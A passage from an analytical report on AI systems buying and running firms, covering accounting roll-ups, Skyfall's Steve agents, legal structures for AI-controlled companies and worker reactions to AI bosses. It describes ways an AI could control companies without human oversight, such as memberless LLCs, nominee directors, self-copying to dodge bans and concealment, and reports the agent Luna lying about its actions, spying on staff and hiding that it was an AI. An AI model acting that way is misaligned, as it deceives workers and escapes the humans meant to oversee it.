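Nearly all the published results come from the buyers or their partners. Dina lists several for Thrive: Current's tax software had processed more than 7,000 returns with 98% accuracy and cut preparation time by over 30%, and Shield's tools had made help-desk resolution 36 times faster. These figures are unaudited and have no published baselines.

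The 98% accuracy figure could refer to whole returns or to single entries. If it refers to whole returns, one in fifty contains a mistake. PYMNTS, however, describes it as the accuracy of data entry. Suppose a return has 50 entries and the software gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole return is correct is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The software could still save time, but an accountant would have to find and fix at least one mistake in nearly two returns out of three.

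It is also unclear which firms the figure of 7,000 returns refers to. PYMNTS, citing OpenAI, reports that a pilot of an earlier version covered 7,000 returns, reached 97% accuracy and cut preparation time by a third. That pilot was at Crete, a separate group of accounting firms that Thrive also backs. There may have been two similar batches of returns, or reports may have credited one batch to both groups.

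The companies that vouch for the software have a large financial stake in it. Thrive Capital has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings. SoftBank, one of the lead investors in Thrive Holdings' latest round, has committed more than $64 billion to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS. The numbers may be accurate, but these ties are a reason to want someone else to check them.

Numica says that the profit margin at its first practice rose from 37% to 52% within two months, and it expects the margin to reach 70%. If revenue stayed constant, costs fell from 63 to 48 per 100 of revenue, a cut of about 24%. A 70% margin would mean costs of 30, less than half the original level. Staff are usually the main cost of an accounting practice, so Numica could probably reach 70% only by employing fewer people or giving each of them many more clients. Some of the early gain may have nothing to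 do with AI. For example, an owner who goes part-time may draw less pay, and central billing may be cheaper.

No independent figures on retention, quality or margins seem to be public for any of the roll-ups. They would not be very hard to collect, since payroll records could show how many accountants leave in the first year, as they did for Kim's startups, and the number of tax returns needing correction would give some indication of quality. But even good data would cover only a short period. Numica has been through only one spring tax season, when an accounting practice is under the greatest strain. The pharmaceutical and biotechnology studies followed inventors for five years, and some of the losses took a few years to develop.

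### The $100 billion fund for manufacturers

Manufacturing is harder for software to learn from documents than accounting is. The largest proposal to buy firms and bring AI into them nonetheless concerns manufacturers. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would do this. He had met large asset managers, including on trips to the Middle East and Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026).

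The fund is linked to Prometheus, an AI company that Bezos runs with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. Prometheus wants to build what it calls an artificial general engineer. Bezos gives the example of designing and producing a jet engine with 10% more thrust but no other changes, which can take ten years. He wants tools that make such work at least ten times faster.

*估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese article about Prometheus, reports what the two men said at a conference in November. They said that designing an analogue chip, a radio or a valve used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months, and that Prometheus's system does it in 12 hours. They also said that Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, is testing the tools on two projects. Bezos said that nobody learns engineering just by reading. He said he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a terrible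 gymnast, and that six of history's greatest physicists, locked in a room, would probably have no idea how to make a toaster oven.

Polanyi could have used the same examples, which also suggest why Prometheus might want to own manufacturers. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reports that Bezos and Bajaj accept that there is no equivalent of the internet for manufacturing data that an AI could learn from. The proposed holding company would buy old industrial firms, which would give their data to Prometheus and presumably get its tools in return. An owner can collect test results that an independent manufacturer might refuse to share for fear that Prometheus's tools would pass the benefit to competitors.

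The data might still leave out much of the know-how. Drawings, machine logs and reports of failed prototypes are records, and by Bezos's own argument an AI cannot become an engineer by reading records. But an owner could also add sensors, run experiments on the production line, and have engineers try the AI's designs and explain what is wrong with them. The engineers would have to stay and cooperate, so a fund that bought manufacturers for their data would depend on retaining staff almost as much as one that bought manufacturers for their output. Prometheus could also get some of this help without buying a company. Bezos describes Blue Origin, which has no corporate tie to Prometheus, as a case study for a customer.

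There is no public sign that the fund exists yet. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI*, published the day after the first report, noted that SoftBank's Vision Fund was the only private fund that had ever raised close to $100 billion. Nobody had explained whether the new fund would belong to Prometheus or just buy its software. Bezos and Bajaj declined to discuss the fund when Prometheus announced that it had raised $12 billion for itself at a $41 billion valuation.

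If it goes ahead, it will have more than thirty times what Thrive Holdings has raised. That would buy many medium-sized manufacturers, but not ASML, which is worth several times as much.

### A theme park for AI managers

At the roll-ups, people run the firms and software does some of the tasks. Skyfall AI, which has offices in San Francisco and Toronto, wants software to manage the firms too. Two of its three founders previously started Maluuba, a Canadian AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017. Before buying any real businesses, Skyfall tested AI managers on a computer game.

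*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the game and its results. Most of the researchers work at Skyfall. The player manages a theme park on a grid of 20 by 20 squares and takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or setting a price. Simulated guests then spend the day there, getting hungry, avoiding long walks and favoring rides near water, though their choices are partly random. The score is the value of the park at the end, mainly cash plus the resale value of rides and shops. The easy version lasts 50 days. The medium version lasts 100 and makes the player pay for research before building better attractions.

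The researchers gave each AI model the game's manual and its five most recent days of play. In some runs, the model could first spend 100 days in a practice park and write notes for itself. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the best human results.

| Model | Easy | Easy, after practice | Medium | Medium, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
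| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The best human players scored about 11 times as high as the best model on the easy version and 15 times as high on the medium one. The comparison favors the humans, because their scores came from an online leaderboard where people could retry each park as often as they liked and share strategies. Skyfall's researchers call the human scores a ceiling, not a like-for-like comparison. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones would very likely do better.

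Claude and Gemini did nothing on more than 40% of their turns. In 14 games, models other than GPT-5 paid to research a better roller coaster, but in 13 of those games they never built it, usually because it was too expensive. They planned each step separately and didn't account for what the park could afford later.

Practice helped the models little and often made them perform worse. In their notes, they tended to repeat the manual or to attribute a result to their latest action when it depended on the whole layout of the park. This is worrying for an AI that has just bought a firm, because it would have to learn how the firm works from noisy data collected over a limited number of days. Kokotajlo expects superintelligences to need much less practice than people do, but these models, at least, could hardly use the practice they had.

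Skyfall proposes giving the AI a world model, a simulation of the business in which it can try out decisions before making them. The researchers tested this with GPT-5 Nano, a small model. When it could look four days ahead in a perfect copy of the game, its score on the easy version rose from 0.29% to 0.96%. When it used an existing method that learns a model of the game from experience, its score fell to 0.06%. The simulation helped when it was accurate, but the buyer of a real business can't get a perfect simulation of its customers.

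### Three small businesses

In July 2026, Skyfall announced that it would buy a small online business for up to $1 million, let its AI run the business and try to double revenue in six months. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reports that the AI was to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Sam Pasupalak, one of the founders, said that the AI's success in the theme-park game had given Skyfall confidence. He presumably meant Skyfall's own system, since the published scores for other models are too low to justify much confidence.

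By November Skyfall had bought three digital businesses and launched Steve, the network of AI agents that runs them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, gives the early results, which came from the company:

- The first business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%.
- The second was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase.
- The third was too new to judge.

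According to Skyfall AI's own announcement, Steve had run the first two businesses for a little over two months and the third for a week. The first business's revenue grew over "the last quarter", which is longer than Steve had run it, so part of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall has not named the businesses or said how large they are. A business that earned $1,000 a month could more than double its revenue by finding a few new customers. The revenue figures also don't account for what Steve spent on advertising, and there is no similar business under a human manager for comparison.

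Whether the second result is an improvement depends on how fast revenue was falling before. Skyfall says that this business had been shrinking for five years and is now stable, with new customers arriving. A 3% drop over two months would be a clear improvement if revenue had been falling by 5% a month, but it would be what one would expect without Steve if revenue had been falling by 1.5% a month.

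### How Steve makes decisions

Steve's agents specialise in areas such as growth and engineering. They compare possible actions using a simulation of the business, written in code from its records. For instance, a cheap advertising campaign may attract many visitors who buy nothing, so Steve can estimate the sales and cost of a narrower campaign before spending the money. It then compares the forecast with the result and adjusts the simulation. The same approach worked with a perfect simulation of the theme park but failed with a learned one. Skyfall's announcement gives no figures for how accurate Steve's forecasts have been.

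A human owner sets the goals and approves major decisions. Before Steve acts, its software checks the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers against a set of rules. It then carries out the action, carries it out and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve give refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. Steve can rewrite parts of its own code and instructions, but only within the owner's rules.

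One incident shows that a firm made up of AI agents needs routines too. During an ordinary website update, the growth agent asked the engineering agent to put the new version online. The engineering agent sent the job straight back, and the two kept passing it to each other. Neither took responsibility, and one lacked the access it needed. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent decides what to do when two others disagree.

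Two people in an office would probably have settled this with a short conversation, or one of them would have complained to the boss. In Nelson and Winter's terms, the agents had no settled understanding of who did what. Unlike anyone in a human firm, Steve fixed the problem by writing the new rule into its software, so the rule will not fade if nobody uses it for a year, and Skyfall can install it in the next business it buys. This is a very small example of Patel's prediction that automated firms could copy what they learn. The same kind of mistake would be more expensive in a chip factory, where a job that nobody takes on can ruin a batch of wafers.

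### What Skyfall bought

Skyfall has tested very little of what an AI would face when taking over a working firm with its staff. It looked for businesses that the owner ran alone or with one to five employees or contractors. According to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), any workers would receive a "generous departure package" and help finding another job. Skyfall has not said whether anyone worked at the businesses it bought. Either way, it was buying products and customers more than human routines.

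Some tacit knowledge may still have been lost. The founder of a small software business often knows why a strange piece of code is there, or which customer will leave if a particular button moves. But this would normally be one person's skill rather than a routine. An AI can also read the code and old support messages, and test changes on a copy of the product. Such a business is therefore close to the easiest case for an AI buyer.

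A critic writing for UNLEASH (2026) thought that the experiment had a decent chance of working, but would prove only that running a small software business had been mostly administration. This is a little unfair, since the models in the theme-park game were bad at administration. But the critic's main doubt seems right, because success with a tiny business would be little evidence of an ability to lead a large organisation. Pasupalak himself accepts that AI cannot replicate some human skills, such as managing the relationships within a business.

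He also told BetaKit that the departure packages would apply to the larger companies Skyfall hopes to buy later, where departing staff would probably take much more know-how with them.

None of these buyers has yet bought a firm, kept its workforce and let an AI run it. The roll-ups keep the staff, but people still run the firms. Skyfall puts an AI in charge and plans to do without the staff. Its next purchases will not change this, because the $2 million it has set aside is for five early-stage startups that Steve is to run entirely by itself.

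## Law and worker behaviour when an AI is in charge

When Skyfall buys a business, people still sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) lists these as the only duties that humans keep. Unlike a human buyer, an AI that took over a larger firm would also need people to act for it legally, and its staff might object to working for software.

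### Shares and board seats

Under current American law, an AI cannot own shares in its own name, because AI systems are not legal persons with their own rights and duties, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. But the company that runs the AI can own shares, and so can any company the AI controls in practice.

An AI cannot sit on a board either, but some countries let one company be a director of another, and an AI might control the company that holds the seat. In the table, the entries for American states come from *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and those for Europe come mainly from Dachs and Dünser (2026), in *Report on the Conference ‘Boards Inc’*.

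| Place | Can a company be a director? |
|---|---|
| California, Delaware, Nevada | No |
| Germany, Austria | Generally no |
| Switzerland | Generally no, though recent reforms relaxed the ban |
| Britain | Yes, but at least one director must be a person |
| France, Luxembourg | Yes, but a named person must act for it |
| Netherlands | Yes |

The British requirement for at least one human director comes from a section of the Companies Act, *Companies required to have at least one director* (2021). Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks it is easy to get round because two corporate directors could outvote the human (*Algorithmic Entities*, 2018). Dachs and Dünser report that reformers now want every British director to be a person with a verified identity.

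### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can get most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any new law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business that has members instead of shareholders and mostly follows a private operating agreement. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, introduced the idea, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets it out in four steps:

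1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts and sue, but no human inside it can overrule the software.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. According to Bayern, Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that an LLC stops being one when it has no members, since New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the rest of a statute, and that New York's law lets an LLC survive the loss of its last member in some situations. This shows that an LLC can exist for a time without members, but it is weaker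 support for an LLC that never has members again. Bayern notes that New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member.

Bayern suggests two ways to avoid the problem. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the LLC can keep human members who are unable to interfere. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, and an agreement that requires the consent of 990 of them to change. The founder pays 20 members to vote against everything, though 11 would be enough to block a change. A court could still dissolve the LLC, but Bayern says courts rarely do this.

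Only one state would have to accept such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. No court seems to have ruled on such a company yet.

LoPucki extended the argument from LLCs to ordinary corporations. Delaware requires directors to be people, but the Delaware Code lets a corporation's charter give the board's powers to somebody else. To test this, LoPucki formed a corporation under a charter that gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. The state accepted the filing. This is decent evidence that a filing office will accept such a charter, but a judge might disagree if somebody challenged the arrangement.

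Unlike Bayern, LoPucki thinks such companies would be dangerous. Nobody could deter them by threatening a human controller with prison, and they could copy themselves cheaply. In one of his examples, an AI company has copies in ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning it. On average, one copy would survive. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65%. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two other researchers.

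Bayern responds that software can already do nearly all of this with the help of one willing human or company. He is probably right about takeovers, because an AI working for a rich AI company could buy firms through its employer. It would need a company without people only if it wanted to act without its employer's consent.

### Directors who do as they are told

An AI with enough votes could also keep a human board and choose its members. Directors must by law act in the company's interest, but LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, who sign what the real controller tells them to sign. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can normally replace directors without calling a meeting, so it rarely needs to persuade those who disagree.

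This would work less well at a company listed on a stock exchange, whose investors expect well-known directors. LoPucki thinks an AI could still recruit some, as Facebook did even though Mark Zuckerberg could remove any of them. Large companies paid directors $200,000 to $400,000 a year for a few meetings.

Keeping the AI's control secret would be harder, because American rules require anyone who controls more than 5% of a listed company's shares to disclose it. Suppose that an AI's company owns 51% of an investment firm, which owns 40 million of a listed company's 100 million shares. LoPucki calculates that the AI's company would have to report 20.4 million shares. It would not have to mention the AI, because the AI is not a person, but a large shareholder with no human owners would attract suspicion. The AI could get people to claim that they controlled the shares, but those claims would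 be false. LoPucki concludes that the AI could conceal itself only by committing securities fraud.

### New laws in both directions

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill to do the same by 94 votes to 2. The enacted laws do not settle whether an AI may run a corporation, which is already a legal person. Bills in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri Senate would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. But a ban in Ohio might have little effect on a company formed in Delaware if other states keep deferring to the law of the state where a company is incorporated.

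Delaware, by contrast, is considering a kind of company through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, as part of a trial under official supervision (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). Cawley (2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*), apparently writing about the same plan, says that such a business would need only one human. The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn (2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*) identified transparency as a big open question.

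In Argentina, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May to create a category for AI-operated companies, as PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports. The bill is less radical than its publicity suggests, since it requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. The promoter would presumably want a veto over large purchases, because they could lose everything they own.

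Unlimited liability is one answer to an objection by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. A company with $10 million that causes $10 million of harm can pay its victims in full. If the owner has divided the business into ten companies with $1 million each, and one of them causes the same harm, the victims may get only a tenth of what they are owed. Zucca adds that a defect in one AI model could simultaneously cause harm at every company that uses it.

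### Waiting for permission

Even a buyer with full legal standing may need permission to buy a firm. In the United States, the parties to a large deal must notify the competition authorities and normally wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the wait continues until both companies have supplied it, and usually for 30 days after that. The European Commission has 25 working days for a simple case and normally 90 more for a difficult one. The buyer may not start running the target until the deal is cleared. Meanwhile, the staff know about the sale, and the best of them can look for other jobs before the buyer has any authority to reassure them.

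Competition authorities worry especially about a buyer that could cut off its rivals. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, and gave up in 2022 after the American authorities sued to block the deal. An AI company that bought ASML to send ASML's chipmaking machines to its own factories would be planning the kind of cut-off that these authorities try to prevent.

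Governments also review purchases for national security. In the United States, a committee examines foreign buyers, usually for up to 90 days, and the president then has 15 days to decide. In 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese group from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and the bid for the whole company failed. A Dutch law in force since 2023 covers sensitive technology, including semiconductors. It applies to Dutch buyers as well as foreign ones, and for some technologies it covers stakes as small as 10% of the votes, so buying ASML gradually would not avoid it.

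The delays are long compared with the lead that Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed. ASML's own purchase of Cymer, which Cymer's board supported, took from October 2012 to May 2013. Intel abandoned its purchase of Tower, an Israeli chipmaker, in August 2023 after waiting 18 months for Chinese approval. An AI company six months ahead of its rivals could lose its whole lead while waiting. The American government could speed up its own reviews, as Alexander assumes for the car factories, but not Dutch or Chinese ones.

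An ordinary supply contract with ASML would avoid most of this, but hiring ASML's engineers might not. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology. The British competition authority decided that it could review the arrangement as a merger, but then cleared it.

An owner can lose control of a firm even after a takeover has been approved. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and a court suspended its chief executive. Nexperia's Chinese unit then told its employees that they could ignore instructions from the Dutch head office. For some weeks the owner, the Dutch managers and the Chinese factory worked against one another, and owning the shares could not resolve the conflict. The government suspended its order in November.

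### How people respond to software as a boss

Researchers have tested separate parts of a manager's job, and the results depend a good deal on which part the software does.

People seem to accept software as an interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Humans made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. The last two figures are nearly equal, so among people who started work, those interviewed by an AI were about as likely to stay as the others. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. But these applicants wanted the job, and a single interview with an AI is much easier to put up with than an AI boss.

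Workers are less willing to accept an AI's judgement of them than its decisions about their tasks and schedules. In a 2018 online experiment with 228 participants, *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Min Kyung Lee described managerial decisions and varied whether a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants found the two about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work. For hiring and evaluation, they thought the algorithm was less fair and trusted it less. However, they were only imagining these situations.

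*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021), by Siliang Tong and colleagues, is more informative because it reports a field experiment on employees. The experiment separated the quality of the feedback from the effect of knowing its source. Feedback from the AI improved employees' performance, but telling them that an AI had produced it made their performance worse. The harm was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. This is mildly encouraging for an AI that buys a firm for its know-how, since long-serving staff often know the most. But those employees had learned to trust the employer that introduced the AI, whereas long-serving staff at an acquired firm have no history with their new owner.

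Workers seem to resist constant monitoring more when an algorithm does it than when a person does. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek ran four experiments with 1,195 participants in all for *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). In two of them, participants generated ideas while either a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In the largest experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre and said they would resist monitoring by an algorithm more than monitoring by a person.

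Brice Corgnet's *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (2023) had either a human boss or an algorithm dismiss one of two workers. Surprisingly, dismissed workers reacted less badly to the algorithm. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the human could choose freely, so people may simply have preferred a known rule to a boss's discretion. An AI that used such a rule in a real firm would still need a good measure of productivity, and the worker a routine most depends on may not have the highest individual output.

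The law may also require a human to make some decisions, such as dismissing a worker. European data-protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. A newer European directive on platform work, which covers people such as delivery riders, requires a human to make any decision to end somebody's contract or close their account.

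### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has put AI agents in charge of small businesses with human staff. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop managed by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to AI Directory, Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and can use a company credit card, a phone, email and the shop's security cameras.

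Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handles prices, stock and suppliers. People did take jobs under an AI, although AI Directory reports that Luna did not tell applicants it was one. Fortune (2026) explains that Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. This makes accepting the job much less risky, because workers can turn to a human company if Luna treats them badly.

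Luna managed the store unevenly, making mistakes with staff schedules and placing large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done, spied on employees and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

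Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona hires the staff and orders the supplies, and Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* names one barista it hired, Kajetan Grzelczak. The best account of how the staff get on with Mona comes from Andon Labs itself, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, to avoid the problem of fresh ones spoiling. The baristas eventually put its strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

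The café staff corrected Mona and made fun of it, much as people do with an incompetent but harmless human boss. Employees who wanted it to fail might have left it to find out about the eggs by itself. Their response is a better sign for an AI owner than silent obedience. But a barista risks little by working for a bad manager for a few months, and the staff joined a new business, so they had no earlier boss to miss. If Kim is right about why acquired workers leave, the staff of a firm that an AI had bought would be more resentful, because they never chose to work for it.

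In 2022 a much larger employer, the Chinese games company NetDragon, gave an AI called Tang Yu the title of rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. NetDragon said Tang Yu would speed up internal processes and provide data and analysis to support decisions. The company does not seem to have reported any acquisition, dismissal or change of strategy that Tang Yu decided alone, and human executives continued to run the group. The appointment therefore provides almost no evidence on how thousands of employees would respond to an AI with real authority.

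### Would the staff need to know?

Perhaps most workers would hardly notice if an AI took over their firm. Many employees could not name their firm's largest shareholder, and power plants ran about as efficiently as before when only their parent company changed. If the AI owned the firm through a holding company and kept the same managers, pay and working hours, a technician's day might not change.

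Keeping the AI secret would be difficult. The managers would soon wonder who was writing such detailed questions. European law requires employers to tell people when software alone makes important decisions about them. It also requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. At a large Dutch company such as ASML, the works council, which represents the staff, has a right to advise on a transfer of control and can challenge the decision in court. It would ask who the buyer was. If employees discovered the truth only later, they could reasonably conclude that the new owner's other assurances, on which implicit contracts depend, were worthless too.

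Few workers would probably quit just because an AI owned the firm, if it was open about being an AI and stayed in the background. The evidence is indirect, since none of the experiments involved a takeover, but most of the bad reactions were to software that judged or watched people, and a distant owner would do little of either.

An AI has to watch workers closely to learn a firm's routines. Schlund and Zitek found that people resisted algorithmic monitoring less if they believed its purpose was to help them improve. An AI could truthfully give that purpose if it meant to keep the staff, but not if it was learning their jobs to replace them.
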